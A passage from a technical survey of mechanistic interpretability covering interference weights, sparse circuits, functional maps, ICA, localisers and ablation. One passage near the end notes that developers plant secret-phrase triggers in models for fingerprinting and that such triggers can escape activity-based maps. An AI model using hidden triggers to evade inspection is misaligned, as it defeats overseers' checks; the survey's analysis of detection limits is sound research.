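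The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets this bound exactly. Its squared weights sum to 12.5, of which 5 comes from the intended weights. The other 7.5 comes from the weights between neighbours, which are 0.31, and between features two places apart, which are −0.81. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the sum is at least 65,536, and at least fifteen sixteenths of it comes from weights between unrelated features. Those weights can be small, around 0.06 each, but there are nearly 17 million of them.

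These are interference weights, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compared two ways of defining them. One takes the difference between the weight a network has and the weight it would have with enough room. The other goes by effect: remove the weight, and if the loss does not rise, it was interference. Both are expensive to apply to a large model. A simple size threshold would be cheap, but in their more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. (They presented all this as an informal note and asked readers to treat it as preliminary.)

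### Reweighting by joint activity

A virtual weight has no effect on a token unless its source is active there. It also rarely matters if the target stays off. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. The first version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

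This is the average direct contribution of $s$ to $t$, counting only tokens where $t$ is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, had used the same quantity earlier. The second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which $t$ is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret:

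$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

If a virtual weight is 0.8 but its two features are never active together, its ERA and TWERA are both zero. If another virtual weight is only 0.05 but its source feature has strength 4 whenever the target is active, its TWERA is 0.2. Its ERA depends on how often the target is active, and is 0.0002 for a target active on one token in a thousand.

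In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest raw virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these and kept the related ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that many virtual weights connect features that are never active together in millions of tokens. Using statistics on joint activity reduced the scores of unrelated pairs.

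For arithmetic in Haiku, they used a cruder filter, keeping only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The raw virtual weights between these features were mostly interpretable. Features for the individual numbers fed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which in turn fed features for sums ending in 5.

Both filters use activity, so the resulting map is no longer purely structural and, like a functional map, depends on the text used. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA is not fully weight-based because it depends on its dataset. TWERA also does more than remove interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that it gave high scores to many extremely small virtual weights. It can also miss inhibitory connections. If a source reliably switches its target off, the two are never active together, so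 the score is zero however important the connection is.

Cross-layer transcoders can make a graph easier to read by collapsing chains of features, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this may hide steps the model takes. On an analogy about capital cities, transcoders trained one layer at a time showed a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoder can rewrite a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones and still match its behaviour. When this happens, the virtual weights describe the transcoder exactly but are a poor guide to how the original network computes its output.

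### Which weights lower the loss in a one-layer model

Joint activity shows that a connection is in use, but not whether it improves the predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured this directly in a transformer small enough to allow it. The model has one layer, four heads, a residual stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, which would complicate multiplying the weights together. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP and multiplied out every path between the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the features and the logits.

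| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, direct | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, direct | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through a head | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 |
| Input to input, setting attention scores | 104.9 |

That makes about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the original number. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original once the transcoder's error is added back.

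Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would shift the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to the logit of token $j$, the formula is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

with $s$ the activity of the source and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to token $j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is what separates this from sheer size. A push on a token with a probability of one half counts about 250 times as much as the same push on a token with a probability of one in a thousand.

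Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\, \mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the correct token})\big]$$

If $w$ is positive, the first term is negative, because probability given to $j$ is taken from other tokens. The second term offsets this only when $j$ is correct. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse on average.

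The leading example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to follow the token "IN" with "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, the second term is always zero and the weight can only do harm. It does little harm because other paths push the "utions" logit down so far that its probability stays tiny. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings. This is unusually clean evidence of interference because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain the large weight.

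The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as are those of a feature for Chinese text, which lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Selecting the more effective connections doesn't always remove harmful weights. Some remain among the helpful ones for a feature active at the ends of French words.

A third feature, active on newlines in blocks of code, shows that a large weight can be misleading even when it carries a real signal. Its strongest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but attention supplies a nearly equal and opposite contribution from position, so their sum is roughly constant wherever the newline appears. The important weights, which ranked near the top by effectiveness, are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives those tokens about as much input as it gives newlines, but the negative weights keep the feature off for them.

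Across the whole model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. Within each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight exceeds every harmful one by a factor of ten or more. Removing weights from the least effective upwards also costs little at first:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens. Removing weights by size gave far worse results at every level. But 15% of 331 million weights is still about 50 million, and the original model had 2.9 million. Keeping 1%, which is close to the original count, badly damaged performance.

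Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would allow further pruning, because too many of the weights are helpful. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens each, and 47.6% were helpful on average. That figure alone is weak evidence, since 12.7% had no effect and the rest split almost evenly between helpful and harmful, as they might if most of the measured effects were noise. But tens of percent are still helpful when only statistically clear cases are counted. A filter that kept every helpful weight would therefore keep tens of millions, and pruning by effectiveness already reaches a similar density before the loss rises much.

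Fewer weights might be enough, because most of the helpful ones help very little. In the sample, 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would be about 8 million weights. Keeping 99% of the total would take 13.6%, or 45 million. But finding the right 2.43% would mean measuring every weight separately, and the effects of removing single weights may not add up when millions are removed at once.

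Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the basis, or choice of nodes. A computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 word endings can precede any of 1,000 word beginnings. Connecting the individual tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove them. With one node for "word ending" and one for "word beginning", about 2,000 connections would be enough. Turner and colleagues do not identify such a basis for their own model, whose four heads probably also mix several functions.

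### Training for few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Rotating the residual stream would remove these zeros, so single coordinates can represent single concepts, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

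Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, freezing every other node at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. An early MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, and copies the quote type forward.

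The best evidence for these circuits comes from a different task, closing nested lists. The circuit for this task measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the small circuits often did something different from the model they came from:

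- Drori changed a pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy on this nonsense. The real task needed about 10.
- In one pronoun circuit the head attended evenly to every token, while in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name.
- One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model and did not do so in the original.
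- In a simplified IOI task, all the sentences used for the search had one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Out of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the second rule.

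One explanation, from a reply to the post, is that fixing thousands of nodes at once gives the search so much freedom that it can remove selected effects to make the remaining errors cancel and leave the right answer. The reply's writer recommends having an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are chosen. In another reply, a commenter questions Drori's choice to set discarded nodes to zero in the replication. Drori did this because it gave smaller circuits, but the commenter's own experiments had generally shown the opposite. Drori later allowed that setting the nodes to their averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have taken about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun.

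Drori criticizes the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the weights without searching for circuits. They removed one MLP weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for the tokens where the removal mattered, and checked the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

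| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. The rules specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also cover only patterns in nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract roles count as failures.

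The larger obstacle is that sparse models need far more compute, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of equally capable dense models. They do not expect the method to reach frontier models. They tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps translating between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with the other type of quotation mark. A second test, on a colon after a line of code, showed a weaker effect.

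Other researchers start from a finished dense model and train it further. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) cut attention to about 0.4% of its connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters without raising the loss, and the circuits then found in those models had up to 100 times fewer edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) concentrates one behaviour in a smaller circuit, keeping each cut only if it preserves both the behaviour and general language modelling on held-out text. All 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit can be tested, which would be infeasible with 400 edges. But further training changes the weights, so a map of the new model may not describe how the original worked.

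Sparse transcoders avoid this by leaving the model unchanged. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a mask that switches individual virtual weights on or off, with a penalty for each one left on, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Drori called the early results moderately encouraging. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalised the number of input features that affect each output feature. Both methods are meant to find a better basis and a sparser map at once. The penalty can also remove connections that the model uses, so a missing edge in such a map is weaker evidence that a connection is absent than a zero weight in a weight-sparse transformer.

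## Which heads, neurons and features are active together

TWERA and similar scores use joint activity to filter a map built from the weights. A functional map connects components whose activity tends to rise and fall together on a body of text, without using the weights. Researchers can make one without a particular task or a theory of what any component does. But they have to choose the text, the number to record, the measure of dependence and the method of grouping, and each choice can change the result.

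### The text and the signal

Li and colleagues mapped the heads of GPT-2 small using 100,000 tokens from The Pile, a public collection of varied text. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded every head at a single position in each of 2,000 short passages. Xu did this twice, once with artificial sequences that call for induction and once with natural text.

A head's output is a vector, but most measures of dependence need a single number. Li and colleagues take the length of the vector $o_i(t)$ that head $i$ adds to the stream at token $t$:

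$$x_i(t) = \|o_i(t)\|_2$$

Xu uses the head's largest attention weight as its signal, which is near 1 when the head attends to one position and small when it spreads its attention widely. A head that attends entirely to one token but copies almost nothing from it scores high on Xu's signal and low on the other signal. Neurons are simpler, since a neuron's activation is already a number. For learned features, which are zero on most tokens, researchers often record only whether the feature is active.

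Both head signals measure magnitude and ignore content. Suppose one head writes a vector $v$ and another writes $-v$ at the same tokens. Their outputs cancel, but their lengths correlate perfectly, so the map shows the strongest possible edge between them. Or suppose a head writes one vector after a male name and a different vector of equal length after a female name. The length never changes, so the head has no edges, although its output depends entirely on the name. The largest attention weight has the same weakness because it measures how strongly a head attends to a single token without identifying that token.

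### Measuring dependence between two features

The usual measure for continuous signals is the Pearson correlation. A common choice for on-off signals is the phi coefficient, which is calculated from a table of counts. Suppose that in 10,000 blocks of text, feature $i$ is active in 1,000, feature $j$ in 500, and both in 400.

| | $j$ active | $j$ inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ active | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
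| $i$ inactive | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the features were unrelated, they would be active together in about 50 blocks. Phi compares the product of the two cells where the features agree with the product of the two where they differ, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\phi = \frac{400 \times 8{,}900 - 600 \times 100}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 9{,}000 \times 500 \times 9{,}500}} \approx 0.54$$

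This is the same number that Pearson's formula gives when "active" counts as 1 and "inactive" as 0.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried phi and four alternatives on real features in *The Geometry of Concepts*. (This Li is not the first author of *Transformer Connectomics*.) The next table shows phi and three of those alternatives for the pair above and for two pairs whose members are statistically independent.

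| Measure | Pair above | Independent, same frequencies | Independent, $i$ active in 9,500 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard (both ÷ either) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Overlap (both ÷ the rarer feature's total) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Simple matching (share of blocks where they agree) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The overlap coefficient gives its highest value to an unrelated pair, because a feature that is nearly always active overlaps with every other feature. Simple matching gives the linked pair and the unrelated pair nearly the same score, because two rare features are both inactive most of the time and this counts as agreement.

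Phi is also limited by how often the features are active. With these frequencies, it ranges from −0.08, when the two features are never active together, to 0.69, when $j$ is never active without $i$. So for rare features, phi can show a strong positive association but stays close to zero even when the features exclude each other.

Mutual information covers both cases. It is the sum, over all four cells, of the cell's share of the blocks times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the share expected by chance. Here it is 0.076 nats. It has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish attraction from exclusion. Pointwise mutual information uses only the cell where both are active, and here it is ln(400/50), or about 2.1. It heavily favours rare pairs. If two features are each active in only one block, and it is the same block, their score is ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

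### Heads that read the same stream

If two signals each consist of a shared part plus an independent part of the same variance, they correlate at 0.5 even though neither affects the other. This common-input problem arises throughout a transformer, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so any correlation between them must come from something other than their influence on each other. Li and colleagues regard common input as the dominant artefact in maps of heads, and say that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude.

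Their remedy comes from brain imaging, where researchers often subtract a signal common to the whole brain. They fit each head's signal to the length $r(t)$ of the residual stream, remove the part that $r$ predicts, and correlate what remains. The result is a partial correlation:

$$\rho_{ij \cdot r} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ir}\,\rho_{jr}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ir}^2)(1-\rho_{jr}^2)}}$$

If two heads each correlate at 0.8 with the stream's length and at 0.70 with each other, their partial correlation is 0.06/0.36, or 0.17, so most of the apparent link came from shared input. If they correlate with each other at 0.55 instead, the partial correlation is −0.25. Brain researchers have long argued over whether such negative values are real or a product of subtracting the shared signal. Li and colleagues set them to zero before looking for groups, so two heads get no edge between them if one tends to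 be active when the other is not.

The correction is partial because it removes only one number per token, while the heads share a vector of hundreds of numbers. Two heads that both respond to quotation marks will still correlate after the correction unless quotation marks change the length of the stream. Strong correlations within layers remained in the corrected maps of both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

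A more thorough approach is to condition on every other component in the map. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, did this for learned features with a pairwise Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each component has a state $s_i$ of +1 (active) or −1 (inactive). Given the states of all the others, the logarithm of the odds that component $i$ is active is

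$$\ln \frac{P(s_i = +1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often component $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between $i$ and $j$ that remains once the states of all other components are known.

Suppose C is active half the time, and A and B each match C's state nine times out of ten, independently of each other. A and B then have a correlation of 0.64. In an Ising model of all three, the coupling is ½ ln 9, or 1.10, between C and each of the others, and zero between A and B, because C accounts for their correlation. Fitting the same model to A and B alone gives them a coupling of 0.76.

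So this correction works only for shared causes that are in the map. Neither Xu's map of attention heads nor the one in *Transformer Connectomics* includes the MLPs, so the correction can't account for an MLP neuron that drives two heads. Xu adapted the method to heads by counting a head as active when its largest attention weight is above its own median. This makes every head active in half the passages, even one whose largest weight only varies between 0.98 and 0.99.

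None of these measures has a direction either. Xu predicts each head from all the others by logistic regression, which gives two estimates for every pair, and averages them into one symmetric coupling. The order of the layers determines the direction any influence would have to take, but it is not evidence that an influence exists.

### From edges to groups

A map of 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, so researchers usually look for groups. Li and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, as Wang did for the structural map. It searches for the division into communities with the highest modularity:

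$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[\frac{E_c}{m} - \gamma \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the communities. $E_c$ is the total strength of the edges inside community $c$, and $m$ is the total for the whole map. $K_c$ adds up the edges of each member of $c$, so an edge between two members counts twice. The subtracted term is the share one would expect inside the community if nodes kept their totals but connected at random. A higher $\gamma$ gives more and smaller communities, and Li and colleagues try 16 values from 0.5 to 2 and keep the division with the highest modularity. (That comparison makes sense only if every division is scored at one common $\gamma$, because raising $\gamma$ lowers the score of any division.)

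Spectral clustering, the main alternative, uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges to give each node a position, with strongly connected nodes close together. It then divides the nodes by position into a preset number of clusters. Xu applies it to the absolute size of the couplings, so two heads that are never focused at the same time can end up in the same cluster. Xu tried five cluster counts and kept the one whose clusters agreed best with a labelling of the heads by what they attend to, which makes later agreement with those labels somewhat less impressive.

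Both algorithms will find groups even in noise, so the groups need to be compared with a null distribution. Li and colleagues create one by breaking each head's signal into waves of different frequencies and shifting the waves at random. This preserves how slowly each signal varies but destroys its alignment with the others. Shuffling the tokens would be too easy a test because it would remove the slow drift in heads' signals. This drift arises because neighbouring tokens come from the same document, and two slow drifts often correlate by accident. Li and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. Its modularity was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the trained model, whose groups partly match the classes of heads in the IOI circuit.

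Groups that score better than chance may still be the wrong groups for a given purpose. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) clustered the units in each layer of small feedforward networks, not language models. They did this once by how similarly the units responded to inputs, and again by how similarly they affected the output or the loss. Different measures of response mostly produced similar clusters, as did different measures of effect, but the clusters by response had little in common with the clusters by effect. Functional maps of transformers group components by response alone, so they may not show which components have similar effects.

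### Independent components

Louvain and spectral clustering put each component in a single group. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows overlap. It treats the recorded signals $X$ as mixtures of a smaller number of hidden sources $S$:

$$X = AS$$

The mixing matrix $A$ gives the strength of each source in each unit, and the units where a source is strong make up one network. A sum of independent signals tends to have a distribution closer to a bell curve than the separate signals do, so ICA finds the sources by searching for combinations of the recorded signals whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible. Brain researchers use ICA to find regions that are active together in scans.

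*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the MLPs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of each MLP layer's output. GPT-2 small has 12 × 768, or 9,216, of them. Each corresponds to a single coordinate of the residual stream, which makes them less natural nodes than the neurons inside the MLP.

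Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks per model from a mixture of news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code, then looked for matches in 100 further samples of each kind. In GPT-2, seven of the ten templates had more than 30 matches each in Wikipedia, mathematics and code, but only four had that many in news. ChatGLM3-6B, the largest model, had only 19 matches in total. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely, so ten templates are too few to capture it. The results fit equally well with larger models having less stable networks. The standard for a match was also loose, since shared units had to make up only 20% of the distinct units in the two networks combined, so two networks of 50 units would match if they had 17 in common.

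Masking the networks did much more damage than masking random units. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2, fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Task | Nothing masked | 15% of units, at random | Ten networks, under 2% of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92% | 91% | 54% |
| Topic of news articles | 86% | 85% | 56% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| Paraphrase detection | 79% | 79% | 74% |

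On the news task, however, masking a single network lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points for six of the ten networks. Masking one network of 36 units lowered it to 57%, nearly as far as masking all ten together. So ICA had identified some units that the model depends on, but a network was not necessarily important just because its units were active together.

The random units are also a weak control. ICA favours units in which a source is strong, and the activity of these units varies more than that of most random units. A fairer comparison would mask units that vary equally but belong to no common network. In the two larger models, masking the ten networks reduced accuracy on several tasks to exactly zero. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%, so these models had stopped giving usable answers, and the result is not evidence that the networks serve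 any particular task.

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, masking every unit outside the networks. They estimated that about 10% of units were enough for acceptable performance. In GPT-2, it took 1,281 units (14%) to match the full model on news topics and 2,109 (23%) on grammatical acceptability.

### Activity as a fingerprint

These networks can be used to detect copied models without any claim about what the networks do. Some developers copy an openly released model, alter it, and present it as their own. Comparing weights is an unreliable way to catch them, because they can reorder a model's units without changing its outputs. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), from the same group, compare activity instead in *FNF*. They run both models on the same ten passages from Wikipedia, extract 64 networks from each model with a variant of ICA, and track each network's average activity from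 token to token. They then compute rank correlations between every network in one model and every one in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, averaged over passages.

| Models | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | same base, one trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 | same base, one trained on 370 million more tokens | 0.60 |
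| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | layers added | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | same family, different size | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

Related models score higher than unrelated ones, and reordering the units leaves the score above 0.99. For the unrelated pair Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, the score was 0.26, while an existing method based on similarity of internal activations gave 0.86. But the highest of 4,096 correlations will be well above zero even for unrelated models, and the gap between the least similar related pairs and the most similar unrelated pairs is narrow. The score also doesn't track the amount of retraining, since Vicuna was retrained far less than Llemma but scores lower.

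### Task localisers

A task localiser starts from a contrast the researcher has chosen, whereas the methods so far derive groups from the data. It picks the units that are more active on one kind of input than on a matched control. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas this way, by comparing scans of people reading sentences with scans of the same people reading lists of made-up words.

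AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For each unit they computed Welch's t-statistic, which is the difference between the mean activities divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{sent}} - \bar a_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{sent}}^2/240 + s_{\text{non}}^2/240}}$$

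The 1% of units with the highest $t$ form the "language network". The units are again coordinates of the residual stream, recorded after every layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 units, so its network contains about 1,300.

Selecting the top 1% of units is not in itself evidence of specialisation, because every model has a top 1%, even one with random weights. AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence by testing the selected units on new material and by ablating them. On the new material, the selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and more to natural language than to equations or computer code. Random units showed a different pattern. Ablating as little as the localiser's top 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding in ten models, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect.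 When the top 1% were ablated, models that would normally continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" produced gibberish.

Other contrasts worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. They looked for units for reasoning about other minds by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, using only ten stories of each kind. Ablating the selected units had the expected selective effect in three of ten models for demanding reasoning and in four of ten for reasoning about other minds.

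A localiser selects units that respond differently to the two sets of inputs, but sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and how predictable the next word is. Even the successful language contrast therefore doesn't show which of these differences the units respond to. Calling them language units also overstates their similarity to the brain's language areas. People with damage to those areas can often still do arithmetic, whereas a model without its language units can't do any task given in words.

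### Groups of learned features

The simplest approach for learned features is to count how often they occur together. *The Geometry of Concepts* did this for about 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The researchers ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through the model, split the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block. They then computed the phi coefficient for every pair and grouped the features with spectral clustering.

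When set to find two groups, the algorithm split the features about equally into those active on code and mathematics and those active on English prose. With three groups, the prose features divided into one set for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and another mainly for scientific papers. All five measures of co-occurrence recovered the code and mathematics group. The groups reflect subject matter, as expected with blocks that long. Two features can be active in the same block but never on the same token, so neither has to help compute the other.

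Features that occurred together also tended to have similar directions in the residual stream. The researchers compared the co-occurrence groups with clusters based on direction alone, and trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from chance, respectively. With 16,000 features, even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from chance, so the relationship exists but may not be strong.

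Bhalla and colleagues looked for much smaller groups. Some concepts, such as days of the week, colours or temperatures, form a curve or surface in the model's activations instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can represent a curve with a few features that are all active everywhere along it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In the second case the features exclude one another, as a feature for Monday and a feature for Thursday would, so a search for features that are active together would put them in different groups. Ising couplings are positive in the first case and strongly negative in the second, so grouping features by the size of the coupling, regardless of sign, can recover both. In a test with 48 artificial shapes, the couplings fell into blocks that matched the shapes.

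The test on real features compared five measures using the three best features each for colours, days and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active given the other separated the three concepts most clearly. Correlation between activation strengths and similarity of direction both failed to separate them. The result for direction seems to contradict *The Geometry of Concepts*, but the scales are very different. Features for code may point in broadly similar directions even though two features for neighbouring temperatures do not. The test also used only nine features, and its results were judged by how the matrices looked.

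Applied to a whole autoencoder without labels, the method recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things. For example, some year features cover a decade, while others respond to a final digit and so are active once every ten years. Features of the second kind are associated with every decade, which makes any grouping less distinct.

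### What the chosen text leaves out

In one of the models Xu mapped, groups of heads appeared with some texts but not with others. Xu used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups matched the labels for what each head attends to. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Model | Artificial sequences | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.183 | 0.199 |
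| Pythia 1B | 0.202 | 0.350 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.193 | 0.006 |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. On natural text its groups vanished. Xu's explanation is that different passages use different experts, which change how the heads behave, so that the patterns average out when one pools all the passages. Splitting the passages into four sets by the experts they used brought the agreement back to 0.191 in one of the sets. With random splits, the best of the four sets averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. A single map of this model on mixed text would have suggested that its heads have no organisation, when at least some of it was hidden by the mixture. (The recovered group was still not a circuit, since ablating it improved the model's predictions.)

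A map of which components are active together misses any mechanism that the sample text never triggers. One of the ten templates that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-3B had 64 matches in samples of code and none in news, Wikipedia or mathematics, so a map made from news would have missed it. Rare mechanisms are also easy to miss, because one that is triggered once in a million tokens has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, and a single appearance is not enough to establish a correlation.

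Some mechanisms are designed to activate rarely. Liu and colleagues mention developers who train a model to respond oddly to a secret phrase so that they can recognise copies of the model. The components that detect the phrase may be inactive on ordinary text, so a functional map of the marked model could look the same as a map of an unmarked one. Researchers can add text that triggers such a mechanism, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

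## Removing components and measuring the damage

Joint activity does not show which components a model needs. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they replace a component's output with an uninformative value and measure how much worse the model does. If $m$ is the chosen metric, such as the loss, and $a$ is the replacement value, the ablation effect of component $A$ is

$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[m(x \mid A \leftarrow a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[m(x)\right]$$

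where the average runs over the inputs $x$. Changing the inputs, the metric or the replacement value can change the ranking of the components.

The replacement also has to happen in the right place. Most transformer code places the outputs of all the heads in a layer side by side, with 64 numbers per head in GPT-2 small, and then multiplies them by one output matrix. Removing a head means overwriting its 64 numbers before that multiplication. After the multiplication, every coordinate contains a contribution from all 12 heads, so overwriting 64 coordinates removes a little of each. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on a task of copying repeated words. The effects measured in the wrong and right places had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not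 overlap.

Ablating an MLP neuron means replacing the number that multiplies its output vector. In models such as Llama, that number is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) overwrite this product in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

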